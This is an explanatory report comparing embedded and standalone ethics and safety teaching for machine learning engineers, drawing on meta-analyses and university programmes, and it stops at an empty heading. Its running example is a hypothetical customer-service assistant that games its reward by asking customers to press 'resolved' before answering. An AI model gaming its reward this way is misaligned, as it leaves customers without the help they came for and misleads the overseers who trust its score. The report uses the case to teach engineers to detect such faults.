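# Does Teaching Safety Throughout Machine Learning Courses Help Engineers Catch Alignment Failures?

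## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Engineers who train machine learning systems usually learn about safety and ethics either in a separate course or as part of their technical courses, alongside optimisation and statistics. Universities have long argued over which works better, and companies that train their own staff face the same choice.

Suppose two engineers review the same training run for an assistant that answers customers' questions. Training rewards the assistant whenever a customer presses a button marked "resolved", and the score has climbed for three days. The transcripts show that the assistant has begun asking customers to press the button before it answers them, but neither engineer has to read the transcripts, and nobody has told them that anything is wrong. One engineer took a semester-long course on AI safety. The other didn't, but her courses on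 statistics, optimisation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) each included some work on how a measure can go wrong. Which engineer is more likely to notice that the score is rising for the wrong reason?

### Separate and embedded teaching

A separate course teaches ethics or safety as a subject with its own lecturer, syllabus and grade. Researchers also call it "standalone" or "dedicated". Embedded, or "integrated", teaching covers the same concerns inside technical courses through modules, assignments or examples.

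Embedded teaching varies widely in size, and *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into four grades. The lightest is a single assignment with a new story, in which students still build the same data structure but for a purpose with social consequences. A self-contained module is a lesson loosely related to the course topic, often led by a visiting philosopher or social scientist. An integrated module returns to a technical topic that the class has already covered. The heaviest is a theme that runs through the lectures, assignments and projects of a whole course. A result for a single assignment may not hold for a semester-long theme, although both count as embedded.

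The main argument for a separate course is that a semester leaves time for long discussion. A specialist can also teach the course. But according to Doore and colleagues, students who study ethics only in a separate course tend to conclude that it is not central to their degree. Embedded teaching avoids giving that impression, but it depends on technical lecturers who may lack the time or expertise. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) also objects that teaching so closely tied to context lacks an overarching framework that students could apply in other contexts.

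That objection is close to the central question, which is how engineers come to notice faults. Embedding should help more if they notice faults out of habits formed during technical work, while a separate course might do better if they need to recognise a general concept in an unfamiliar form, since it has room to teach the concept properly. Either way, the teaching has to transfer, meaning that engineers must use at work what they learned in class. A department can also do both, as Doore and colleagues recommend.

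### How embedded teaching spread in computing

The best-known programme began at Harvard. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) traces it to two elective courses that combined computer science with ethics. The teachers noticed that even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it once they were busy with a technical design task. They concluded that students needed a habit of ethical reasoning more than exposure to it, and that a one-off course would not form that habit.

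In *Embedded EthiCS*, a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy works with the lecturer of a technical course to pick a topic already on the syllabus that raises an ethical problem. The philosopher leads one or two class sessions on it and sets an assignment. The pilot ran for three semesters from spring 2017 and covered fourteen courses. The later journal version of *Embedded EthiCS* puts the lecturer's extra work at about three hours, while a philosopher working 14 to 20 hours a week can handle three or four modules a term. Stanford and the University of Toronto have since built their own programmes. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that by the end of 2023 Harvard's modules had reached every major subfield of undergraduate computing except the theory of computation.

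The idea is older than the Harvard pilot. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and its partner societies publish guidelines for computer science degrees, and the ethics chapter of the 2013 edition, ACM's *SEP*, recommended one required course along with short modules in other courses. The current edition, CS2023, comes from a joint task force of the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). ACM's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes its knowledge area named Society, Ethics, and the Profession as an integral part of most other areas of the curriculum. A table in ACM's *mockup cs2023* gives that area 18 of the 270 core teaching hours. The task force declined to make ethics a separate unit within artificial intelligence because doing so could encourage lecturers to isolate the subject in dedicated sessions, according to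 a passage quoted in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025).

Either arrangement can satisfy ABET, the American body that accredits computing and engineering degrees. ABET expects graduates to make informed judgments on legal and ethical principles, but its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* prescribe topics and leave the courses to each university. ABET has also drafted criteria for degrees in artificial intelligence and machine learning that list "Ethics and responsible AI" among the fundamental topics. CSAB (2026), the society that leads on ABET's computing criteria, reported that the computing commission approved the draft in July 2026, with a final vote due on 6 November and a start in autumn 2027. CSAB expects a decision in autumn 2027 on a separate proposal to add the responsible use of AI to the topics that every accredited computing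 degree must cover.

Ethics teaching in computing programmes is patchy. Dougherty cites one review in which 33% of 250 programmes required a separate computing-ethics course, and another in which 55% of 100 American programmes required ethics in either form. Doore and colleagues describe an earlier review of 500 American programmes, in which 52% required a separate course, so the figure depends heavily on the sample and on what the reviewers counted. Machine learning looks worse than average, since only 12% of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content in a study Dougherty cites.

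What a course teaches as "ethics" also matters. Harvard's pilot module for its machine learning course dealt with discrimination. Students discussed a hiring case, compared formal criteria of fairness and designed a fairer hiring algorithm. None of the pilot's fourteen topics was a system that games its own score. The closest was a module in a programming languages course, where students who had learned to verify that a program meets its specification then asked what an ethical specification would look like. Using research on such modules to predict what engineers will catch in a training run therefore assumes that teaching about fairness or privacy works like teaching about faulty rewards, which may be true but needs evidence.

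### Reward hacking, misgeneralization and oversight gaps

An alignment failure occurs when a trained system pursues something other than what its designers intended, often without their noticing. The customer assistant is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the task its designers had in mind. People do this too. If a call centre pays staff for each call they close, some of them will hang up on difficult callers.

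In misgeneralization, a system behaves as intended during training, then pursues a different goal or relies on a false cue when conditions change. For example, a shopper might buy good avocados for months by choosing the ones with a blue sticker, until the shop changes supplier and the rule stops working. The shopper's earlier purchases would not have exposed the mistake, because the sticker and ripeness had always gone together.

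An oversight gap is a fault in the project around the system, a place where no person or check would detect harmful or unintended behaviour if it occurred. A shop with cameras over the tills but none in the stockroom has such a gap, even if nobody ever steals from the stockroom.

Finding each of these failures requires a different skill. Reward hacking often leaves traces in the outputs, so an engineer who reads transcripts has a fair chance of finding it, provided that she investigates a rising score instead of simply accepting it. Misgeneralization may leave no trace in the training data, so she has to think of a condition missing from the data and test the model under it. To find an oversight gap, she has to set the results aside and list what the team is not recording. Teaching could improve one of these skills without improving the others.

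### From attitude to a better project

Researchers who ask whether teaching "works" may have any of five outcomes in mind. In the case of the customer assistant they would look like this:

| Outcome | What it would mean for the engineer |
| --- | --- |
| Attitude | She thinks that safety matters and is part of her job |
| Knowledge | She can define reward hacking and explain an example |
| Unprompted detection | She sees that the assistant is gaming the button, though nobody has told her to look |
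| Speaking up | She reports it to someone who can stop the run |
| A better project | The team changes the reward, and the assistant answers the questions |

A gain on one measure, such as attitude, does not establish a gain on the next. Harvard's committed students cared about ethics and still forgot it while designing. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, found a similar gap in a survey of 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Their universities taught ethics in some form, yet respondents on average ranked ethical concerns last of six set factors in choosing a job, with pay first. The survey had no untaught group, so it cannot show that the teaching failed, but it does show that a stated concern can carry little weight in a decision.

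Knowledge tests have a similar weakness, because the exam question gives students a cue. A student asked to "give an example of reward hacking" already knows which idea to use, but an engineer looking at a rising curve on a screen has to recognise the problem without a prompt. Even with a cue, people may not use what they were taught. Abdalla and colleagues describe a study in which students on a computing ethics course worked through hypothetical cases, and few referred to the ethical theories from the course.

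Engineers who see a fault may not report it, because of deadlines, hierarchy or the risk of being wrong in public. The CS2023 core topics in ACM's *SEP CS Core* include, in one line, strategies for recognising and reporting systems that may violate the law or professional codes, but an engineer may be able to do one without the other. A report may also change nothing. In interviews that Abdalla and colleagues review, software engineers who had ethical concerns often lacked the power to act on them. Those concerns were mostly about how customers would use the technology, though, and engineers usually have more say over design, which includes a faulty reward. But even if the team changes the reward, it may do so badly, and the system may find another way to score highly without doing what was intended.

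Later steps in the chain can also improve without the earlier ones. An engineer with no interest in ethics may catch the faulty reward because she sees it as a bug. A project may improve because someone installed an automatic check, with no change in what anyone notices. So neither a flat nor a good result on an attitude questionnaire would prove whether teaching had improved detection.

Abdalla and colleagues point out that most evaluations ask students how interested, aware or confident they feel, which are outcomes near the top of the table. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), itself an attempt at such an evaluation, acknowledges that careful assessment of embedded programmes lags far behind their popularity.

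### How to read the numbers

Studies of teaching often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If one class averages 74 on a test, another averages 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = (74 − 70) / 10 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average student in the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from tests that use different scales, but the tests may still measure different things, so a d of 0.5 on an attitude questionnaire does not predict a d of 0.5 on a test of finding faults.

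The cause of a difference matters as much as its size. If researchers test the same students before and after a course, any gain may come from the course, but it may also come from other courses that semester, events in the news or having seen the questions before. To guard against this, researchers can use a control group of similar people who take the same tests at the same times but do not get the teaching. Comparing embedded teaching with no ethics teaching can show that embedding is better than nothing, but researchers need a group that takes a separate course to find out whether embedding is better than that.

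The two groups must also be alike to begin with. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that students who had completed ethics courses scored higher on parts of a questionnaire about their power to change things, after adjustment for demographics and student status. The courses may have raised the scores, or students who already felt more able to change things may have been more likely to take the courses. Randomly assigning students to each kind of teaching is the usual way to separate these explanations.

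Measuring detection means counting both hits, where a reviewer reports a real fault, and false alarms, where a reviewer reports a fault that isn't there. Suppose 20 of 100 training runs contain a fault. One reviewer flags 18 of the faulty runs and 40 of the 80 sound ones. Another flags 14 of the faulty runs and 4 of the sound ones. The first reviewer catches more of the faults, 90% against 70%, but fewer than a third of her 58 flags are correct, compared with 14 of the other reviewer's 18. If safety teaching only made engineers more suspicious, it would raise both hits and false alarms, and would look like a success in a study that counted only hits. Which reviewer a company should prefer depends on how bad a missed fault would be compared with a needless investigation.

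### The search for a direct trial

A direct answer would come from a trial that randomly assigned machine learning engineers or students to the two kinds of teaching and later gave them projects with seeded faults, which are errors the researchers had planted. The researchers would not mention the faults, and would count how many the participants caught and how many false alarms they raised. A brief search in December 2026, using two queries to a single preprint archive, found no such trial. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search could easily have missed one, particularly in engineering education or psychology journals.

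The top result was *Combating The Machine Ethics Crisis* (2020), which argues for blending ethics into machine learning classes because technical lecturers act as role models, practical problems engage students more than long research papers do, and large technical classes reach more people than small ethics seminars. These are sensible reasons to expect embedded teaching to reach more students and hold their attention, but they don't show whether an engineer taught that way would open the transcripts.

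## Does embedded teaching work better than a separate course?

Neither format has a clear advantage on the outcomes that researchers have measured. In the main pooled comparison, separate courses did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two studies compared both formats with an untaught control group, and neither format did clearly better than the other. But these studies mostly measured moral reasoning, knowledge and confidence, while the better arguments for each format concern other outcomes, such as what an engineer will remember when she is busy.

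### Reasons to embed

The argument for embedded teaching most relevant to finding faults is that people tend to remember a lesson when something resembles the setting in which they learned it. A student who first encounters a gamed reward in a reinforcement learning lab sees a rising reward curve and odd transcripts, so a similar curve at work may remind her of the lesson. If she learned the same idea in an ethics seminar, a discussion of ethics would remind her of it, but engineers rarely have one before a training run. However, the cue from embedded teaching can be too narrow. An engineer who learned to distrust a reward curve might not think of the lesson when the faulty measure is a spreadsheet of human ratings. This is the worry behind the earlier objection that embedded teaching lacks an overarching framework.

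Embedding also allows repetition. A student could meet faulty measures in statistics, again in optimisation and again in a final project. Seeing them in a slightly different form each time might keep the student from learning to recognise only one kind. Drake, Griffin and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Ethical Curricula*, recommended teaching engineers ethics at several points in the degree, with examples from their own discipline. This requires many lecturers to take part, though, and adding one module to one course embeds ethics without repeating it.

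Where ethics appears in the timetable can also suggest to students whose job it is. *Developing a Scientific Virtue-Based Approach to Science Ethics Training* (Pennock and O'Rourke, 2016) complains that training in the responsible conduct of research sometimes makes ethics look like a set of outside rules, when it should be part of doing science well. *Teaching broader impacts of science with undergraduate research* (Keiler, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) similarly objects that science degrees often leave ethics out or keep it apart from the science. Keiler, Jackson and colleagues responded with a course that combined a seminar with independent research and taught ethics through each student's own project. The course had its own place in the timetable, but the ethics teaching was embedded in the students' research. Perhaps whether students see ethics as their job depends less on where it is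 taught than on whether the teaching touches work they care about.

Supporters of embedding can also point to Cech (2014), who found in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* that engineering students' concern for public welfare fell during their degrees. If technical courses teach students that such concerns lie outside engineering, a single ethics course would have to counter what all the others teach. That would be a reason to change the technical courses, but the finding is weak evidence that embedded modules would help. Students may lose concern for other reasons, such as debt or the need to find a job soon, and a decline over time does not show whether one way of teaching ethics works better than another.

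### Reasons for a separate course

A separate course gives students much more class time than an embedded module. A course that meets three hours a week for fifteen weeks has 45 hours of class, while a two-lecture module has two or three, so a department would need more than a dozen such modules to match it. May and Luth (2012), in *The Effectiveness of Ethics Education*, expected separate courses to do better for this reason. They argued that with more time, students can learn the standards of their field, practice responding to different problems and become confident in doing so, which should make them more willing to report or correct wrongdoing.

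Without a specialist, the technical lecturers need training to teach the ethics themselves. At the universities that May and Luth studied, lecturers attended a five-day workshop, spread over several months, on moral philosophy, the psychology of ethical decisions, the influence of organisations and how to design a module. Five days is a large commitment for a busy lecturer but still far less training than a specialist has. Too little training could do particular harm in safety teaching, because a lecturer who only half understands reward hacking may teach students to look for the wrong thing.

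A separate course also has someone responsible for it, and students notice if it disappears. An embedded module depends on each new lecturer's willingness to keep it, and it is easy to cut when the term runs short. May and Luth found slight support for this worry about dilution when they asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how far their current coursework covered responsible research. The average was 4.93 in separate courses, 4.68 in courses with embedded ethics and 3.92 in courses with no ethics teaching. Only the separate courses scored significantly higher than those with no ethics teaching, but the gap between separate and embedded courses was small.

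Some lecturers at the workshop also reported that students found it hard to "switch gears" from quantitative material to the more abstract discussion that ethics requires. A separate course avoids this switch, which may help in class, but engineers have to make it on their own in the middle of technical work.

A separate course does not guarantee these advantages. Departments in May and Luth's study were reluctant to give research ethics more than one or two credit hours. Some separate courses used regular cases with weekly written work, others relied heavily on guest speakers, and a few ran online. A department that replaced a good set of modules with a thin course of guest lectures would gain little beyond a specialist slot in the timetable.

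### What the pooled studies found

Watts and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), pooled 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences. The average effect was d = 0.51 for separate programmes and 0.44 for embedded ones, both roughly medium by the usual convention. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap of 0.07 means that the average student in a separate programme would outscore about 53% of students in an embedded one, where 50% would mean no difference.

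Whether the lead could be chance depends on how uncertain each average is. Watts and colleagues reported spreads of 0.05 for separate and 0.08 for embedded programmes. These may be standard errors, which measure how far an average would typically move if researchers repeated the exercise with different studies. If so, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.05² + 0.08², or about 0.094. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval, about 0.18, so the interval runs from about −0.11 (favouring embedding) to 0.25 (favouring separate courses).

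That calculation depends on what the spreads measure. *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions* (Gulseren and Turner, 2019) reprints similar figures from the same meta-analysis but labels them "SD", for standard deviation. If 0.05 were the standard deviation of the individual results, about two-thirds of the separate programmes would have had effects between 0.46 and 0.56. This is hard to believe, because chance alone would scatter the results more widely. A comparison between two classes of 50 students has a standard error of about 0.2, even if the teaching is identical every time. The figures therefore make much more sense as standard errors, though the interval is still a rough guide.

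The difference between formats is modest even at the ends of that interval. An advantage of 0.25 for separate courses would put their average student ahead of about 60% of students in embedded programmes, which might matter to a university if the two formats cost the same. The data make a large average advantage for either format unlikely on the outcomes these studies measured, but they do not establish that the formats are equally good.

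An earlier meta-analysis by Antes and colleagues (2009) favoured separate courses more clearly. It pooled 26 studies, mainly from medicine, health and psychology, and May and Luth cite its finding that separate courses were more effective. This result is not fully independent of the one from Watts and colleagues, who, as Gulseren and Turner note, included the studies that Antes and colleagues had reviewed. With the newer studies added, the two formats came out nearly equal. Embedded programmes may have improved, or the early lead may have been partly luck in a small set of studies.

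The successful programmes in the 2009 meta-analysis were separate from the ordinary curriculum, but they were also interactive and used cases from real work. If embedded programmes relied more on lectures, the benefit of the cases would look like a benefit of separate teaching. Separate programmes can also be short. *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals*, a review of medical and nursing education, included six studies of programmes outside the curriculum, which ran for only 3 to 16 sessions and used dramatised cases, simulations and other practical work. Four other studies used teaching inside the curriculum, also with cases and simulations. Most of the training in the review appeared to work. If the outside programmes did better, the reason might be that short, interactive workshops work well, so the result would not show that students need a long ethics course.

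### Engineering students at Georgia Tech

A pooled average compares separate courses at some universities with embedded teaching at others. A direct comparison requires giving both groups of students the same test, ideally at the same institution. Drake and colleagues could do this at the Georgia Institute of Technology because its engineering college used both formats. About half of its schools, including mechanical and electrical engineering, required students to choose a semester-long course from a list. The rest, including industrial engineering, put ethics modules into required technical courses.

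A 2006 summary of *Engineering Ethical Curricula* describes three groups of students. The 129 students in the separate course spent a semester on ethical reasoning about professional topics with a lecturer who had a doctorate in philosophy. Another 109 took an introduction to modelling in industrial engineering that included two ethics lectures, two short cases worked through in class and a third done as a group lab assignment. The control group was 26 students in a probability course with no ethics content.

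All 264 students took the Defining Issues Test, the field's standard measure of moral reasoning, before and after their course. The test is based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people progress from self-interest through social convention to general principles. Students read short stories about social problems, choose what the main character should do, and rate how much each of a dozen considerations matters to the choice. The P score rises with the weight a student gives to principles. A newer score, N2, also reflects how little weight the student gives to personal interest.

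Students in the separate course improved slightly, with an effect size below 0.2, while those in the module did very slightly worse than before. Neither group improved significantly more than the control group. Drake and colleagues concluded that any rise in scores probably came from taking the same test twice.

This result is disappointing for both formats, but it is less decisive than it looks because the control group was small. With 129 students in one group and 26 in the other, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed a real benefit of 0.2 or 0.3, which would be respectable for a single course. The separate course also had far more hours than the module, was taught by a philosopher, and probably drew students from different branches of engineering. Even if it had produced much better results than the module, it would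 have been impossible to tell whether the format or one of these other differences was responsible.

The test also puts embedded teaching at a disadvantage. If embedding works by tying ethics to technical cues, its benefit should appear when students see those cues again, and the test's stories about general social problems contain none of them. Drake and colleagues partly acknowledged this, noting that a general test may miss the judgment that a particular profession needs, and that recognising a situation that calls for judgment matters as much as judging it well. They were already developing tests for science and engineering. In the meantime, they recommended teaching ethics at several points in the degree. This may be good advice, but they tested only a single module, so their study gives no evidence for it.

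### Three groups at three universities

May and Luth ran a broader quasi-experiment at three universities in the American Midwest, comparing existing groups of students instead of assigning students at random. Lecturers classified their own courses as separate ethics courses, courses with embedded ethics, or courses without ethics. Students in the control group were taking no course with ethics content that semester. Most participants studied engineering or science, about two-fifths were doctoral students, and their average age was 25.

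Students answered a long survey in the first week of the semester and again near the end. It included the Defining Issues Test and 30 multiple-choice questions on responsible research, on topics such as fabricated data, authorship and conflicts of interest. For the other four measures, students rated how readily they consider other people's points of view, how confident they feel about handling an ethical problem at work ("moral efficacy"), whether they would stand up for a position even if they suffered for it ("moral courage") and how much meaning they find in acting ethically.

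May and Luth adjusted the average end-of-semester scores below for gender, level of education and starting score. They also adjusted the four self-ratings for each student's tendency to present themselves favorably.

| Measure | Control | Embedded | Separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral reasoning (N2 score) | 42.5 | 42.9 | 40.8 |
| Knowledge of responsible research (out of 30) | 15.6 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
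| Perspective-taking (1 to 7) | 4.96 | 5.34 | 5.30 |
| Moral efficacy (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Moral courage (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Moral meaningfulness (1 to 7) | 5.62 | 6.13 | 5.83 |

Neither format improved moral reasoning, which was also the result at Georgia Tech. Students in both formats rated themselves higher on perspective-taking, efficacy and courage than the control group did, by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. These figures use adjusted standard deviations, which exclude some of the ordinary variation between students, so the effects would look smaller in unadjusted ones. Students in the embedded format also found somewhat more meaning in ethical conduct than the control group did, but this result was marginal.

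May and Luth predicted that separate courses would do better than embedded ones, but found no significant difference on any measure. The largest gap was on the knowledge test, where students in separate courses got almost two more questions right. If that gap is real, it fits the argument about time, because a separate course can cover more of the rules. Students in embedded courses scored higher on moral meaningfulness, as one would expect if embedding signals that ethics is part of the profession. Both patterns are suggestive at best, because most comparisons involved about 30 or 40 students in each taught group, which put the margin of error on a difference between formats at around half a standard deviation either way. The study could easily have missed a difference much larger than the 0.07 in the pooled data.

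The study also lost many participants. Of 422 potential participants, 150 completed at least one measure at both times, and only 69 completed all of them. The survey took over an hour, and students interested in ethics may have been more willing to finish it twice. May and Luth found that those who stayed differed from those who dropped out in gender but not in age or level of education, though they could not check for differences in commitment. They also compared the groups using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so reaches significance more easily than the usual test.

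Another problem is that the two treatments were not very different. Students in separate courses rated how far their coursework had covered ethical decision-making at an average of 5.56 out of 7, and students in embedded courses rated it at 5.03, a gap that was not statistically significant. The embedded modules may have been unusually thorough, since some of the lecturers had attended the workshop, or the separate courses may have been thin. Either way, the study's finding of similar results comes from comparing two versions of ethics teaching that seemed similar to the students.

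### What mattered more than format

Researchers who do meta-analyses also look for moderators, features of a study or programme that go with larger or smaller effects. Several moderators mattered much more than format. Gulseren and Turner collected the figures from six meta-analyses, including the two already mentioned and one by Medeiros and colleagues (2017), which covered 83 studies of ethics teaching in business schools and companies.

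| Feature | Smaller effect (d) | Larger effect (d) | Gap | Meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Embedded, 0.44 | Separate, 0.51 | 0.07 | Watts and colleagues |
| Attendance | Mandatory, 0.26 | Voluntary, 0.52 | 0.26 | Watts and colleagues |
| Teacher's expertise | Below average, 0.35 | Above average, 0.87 | 0.52 | Watts and colleagues |
| Who ran the study | Someone else, 0.29 | The teacher, 0.61 | 0.32 | Antes and colleagues |
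| What the study measured | Attitudes, 0.16 | Behaviour, 0.46 | 0.30 | Medeiros and colleagues |
| Practice | Infrequent, 0.35 | Frequent, 0.83 | 0.48 | Medeiros and colleagues |

The figures for practice come from studies that measured behaviour. For attitudes, frequent practice made little difference (0.20 against 0.12).

Voluntary attendance could explain the whole gap between formats. Students who choose an ethics course are probably readier to learn from it than students who are required to take one. A separate course is often an elective, while embedded modules reach everyone enrolled in a technical course. If the share of voluntary programmes were 27 percentage points higher among separate programmes than among embedded ones, the 0.26 difference in effect between voluntary and mandatory programmes would alone produce a lead of 0.07 (0.27 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07). Watts and colleagues' comparison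 by format does not adjust for this, so the true difference might be zero or might favour embedding.

The average gain across a department also depends on how many students attend. If a fifth of students take an elective with an effect of 0.51 and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across all students is about 0.10. An embedded module with an effect of 0.44 that reaches every student produces more than four times that gain. A required separate course would also reach everyone, but then the lower figure for mandatory teaching might be the better guide. A company that wants all its engineers to recognise a bad reward should therefore care at least as much about who will attend as about the format.

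Specialist teachers have better results in the data, which is one argument for a separate course. But a specialist can also visit a technical class, as Harvard's philosophers do. In Watts and colleagues' data, programmes with more than two teachers did best, with an effect of 1.07 against 0.36 for a single teacher. Nobody assigned the number of teachers at random, so these programmes may also be better funded or more ambitious in other ways. Still, the result is encouraging for a partnership between an ethicist and a technical lecturer.

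Studies also found larger effects when the person who taught the course evaluated it. A teacher who designs the test knows what is on it and may unintentionally teach to it. She may also be more enthusiastic than a colleague teaching someone else's material. In Watts and colleagues' data, publication status also made more difference than format. Evaluations that find no effect often go unpublished, so averages from the published literature may overstate how well both formats work.

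Medeiros and colleagues counted moral reasoning and ethical decision-making as behaviour, along with moral conduct. A student can therefore do well on a "behavioural" measure by choosing a sensible answer to a written case. The larger effect on behaviour than on attitudes suggests that teaching changes how people work through a problem more than how they feel about ethics, but it provides little evidence about their conduct at work.

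Practice also seems to matter in training to prevent research misconduct. In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), researchers who had reviewed the misconduct literature said that training on plagiarism seemed to work better than general training on research integrity, although results varied. Several of the plagiarism studies ran text-matching software on students' own work or included practical exercises. The reviewers also complained that some studies of integrity courses reported the number and length of the sessions but not the curriculum or how it was taught. Such studies can show that a course was separate and how long it lasted, but they are of little use to a lecturer who wants to copy it.

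Longer programmes were not reliably more effective, which counts against the simplest argument for depth, that more hours produce more learning. On the behavioural measures in Medeiros and colleagues' data, programmes of 4 to 9 hours had an average effect of 0.80, against 0.22 for those of 1 to 3 hours and 0.32 for those of 45 hours or more. But working professionals also gained far more than undergraduates (1.11 against 0.37), and professionals usually attend short workshops, while undergraduates take semester-long courses. The 4-to-9-hour programmes may therefore have done better because of who attended them.

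### Emotion, deliberation and the danger of single comparisons

All of these gaps come from looking at one feature at a time, although features tend to occur together. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the features' effects in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*. They analysed 75 effect sizes from 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020, tested eleven hypotheses about what makes training work, and used regression to examine several features together. Some findings from earlier reviews then did not hold up.

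Earlier reviews suggested that students benefit from being taught with others in their discipline. This would favor embedded modules, which are usually taught to a single discipline, over separate courses, which often draw from several departments. Katsarov and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit, so a department has less reason to keep its machine learning students apart for ethics, at least in research integrity training.

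They found the largest effects when students learned from experience and were emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Teaching based mainly on intellectual deliberation about ethical problems was significantly less effective, although many teachers regard it as the best method. This is a problem for the classic separate course, in which a philosopher leads a discussion of hard cases, and equally for an embedded module that brings the same philosopher into a technical class for the same discussion.

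This result seems to conflict with that of Watts and colleagues, who found that cases with highly emotional content had an effect of only 0.20, compared with 1.03 for cases with little emotional content. The two findings may be compatible, because a harrowing story is different from a task in which the student has something at stake. A story about a patient's death may upset a class without giving it anything to work out, whereas a student who proudly reports her agent's high score and then discovers that the agent cheated has a problem of her own to solve. This explanation is plausible, but neither meta-analysis tested it.

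Katsarov and colleagues also found that the best teaching method depends on the outcome. Students gained more knowledge when they worked individually and when they discussed and applied ethical standards. For other outcomes, successful courses tended not to cover the standards. A university that chooses a format by its average effect across all outcomes could therefore choose badly for the outcome it wants. Separate courses did slightly better on May and Luth's knowledge test, which is relevant but unreliable evidence for a university that wants engineers to know the rules. Neither that result nor the overall average helps much if the university wants engineers to notice problems during technical work.

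### Outcomes that researchers hardly ever measured

Research on ethics teaching has focused on what students can show in writing. Gulseren and Turner found that about 40% of the studies in Watts and colleagues' meta-analysis aimed to improve moral reasoning and judgment, 30% ethical awareness and knowledge, and 20% moral character, which included students' perceptions of themselves. Both direct comparisons in engineering found that neither format improved moral reasoning, the most common target.

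Few studies measure long-term effects or assign students at random. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira et al., 2021) reviewed 26 studies of medical ethics teaching, of which eight included a later follow-up and five described randomisation. Medicine has a strong tradition of controlled trials, so engineering studies probably do no better. Embedding is meant to build a lasting habit, and a test in the last weeks of term cannot show whether it did. Such a test might even favour a separate course, because its students have just spent a semester on the subject.

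Conduct is even harder to measure. *Instructional Assessment in the Classroom* explains that teachers of engineering ethics mainly care about what students do after graduation, when the teachers can no longer observe them. Employers might learn which programmes produce trustworthy graduates, but this could take several decades, which is too long to wait for an evaluation. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) found only four usable studies of students' actual behaviour, two on honesty in laboratory settings and two on donations to student charities. The studies suggested no overall effect, though Schwitzgebel thought the evidence was too limited for a firm conclusion.

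Neither of the two direct comparisons measured whether students notice faults unprompted. They did not give students technical work with a fault in it, and they could not count false alarms. Some studies of ethics teaching measure ethical sensitivity, the ability to recognise that a situation raises an ethical issue. This is closer to unprompted detection, but a case in an ethics study still prompts students to look for an issue, as an exam question does.

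The measures that did improve don't measure detection either. Students in both taught groups in May and Luth's study felt more confident about raising an ethical problem and more willing to accept the consequences, but this helps them catch alignment failures only if they can tell a faulty reward from a sound one.

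## What have embedded modules in computing and machine learning courses been shown to do?

Students mostly like embedded modules and feel more able to handle ethical problems after taking one. It is much less clear whether they get better at finding problems, because most evaluations rely on students' self-assessments. In one graduate machine learning course, researchers compared students' written analyses from the start and end of the semester. The later analyses were somewhat deeper but did not raise more kinds of concern.

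### Inside a machine learning module

Northeastern University puts short ethics modules into several of its computing courses, and Matthew Kopec and colleagues describe two of them in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. One module takes up two 100-minute classes in Data Mining/Machine Learning 1, an undergraduate course on building predictive models. Vance Ricks, a philosopher with some formal training in computer science, taught both classes in autumn 2021.

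Ricks opened the first class with recent failures, including an Amazon hiring algorithm that favoured men. Students then discussed in small groups what makes a procedure fair and what makes an outcome fair. They tried out their ideas in *Survival of the Best Fit*, a web game in which players design a hiring process, and the class discussed whether any group had satisfied both kinds of fairness. Ricks also lectured on how unfairness gets into a system, for example through its purpose or the way its designers collected the data.

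The second class introduced Value Sensitive Design, a method for accounting for human values when designing technology. Students learned to list the people a system affects, work out which values are at stake for them and look for conflicts between those values. They practised on the hiring game and on an imaginary algorithm for university admissions. For homework, groups wrote a "values analysis" of the admissions algorithm. Computer science teaching assistants graded these analyses with a rubric Ricks designed. Of the 200 minutes in class, about half went on lectures and a quarter on small-group work.

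This might help the engineer with the customer assistant indirectly. If she has learned to think about the people a system affects, she may read a few transcripts to find out what using the assistant is like. But the students never had to compare a model's score with its behaviour. The module in Northeastern's artificial intelligence course came a little closer. Meica Magnani gave small groups real systems, such as facial recognition tools, and asked them to diagnose possible sources of bias and predict the harm that might result. This gave the students practice in finding faults, although they knew there was something to find.

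Northeastern's modules were also less closely tied to their host courses than Harvard's. Grosz and colleagues found that Harvard's modules worked best when the technical lecturer helped to design the module, attended the session, referred to ethics at other points in the course and counted the assignment towards the grade. Because of the pandemic and scheduling problems, the philosophers at Northeastern built some of the modules with little input from the technical lecturers. A weak result there would therefore be little evidence of what closer integration could do.

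### What students reported

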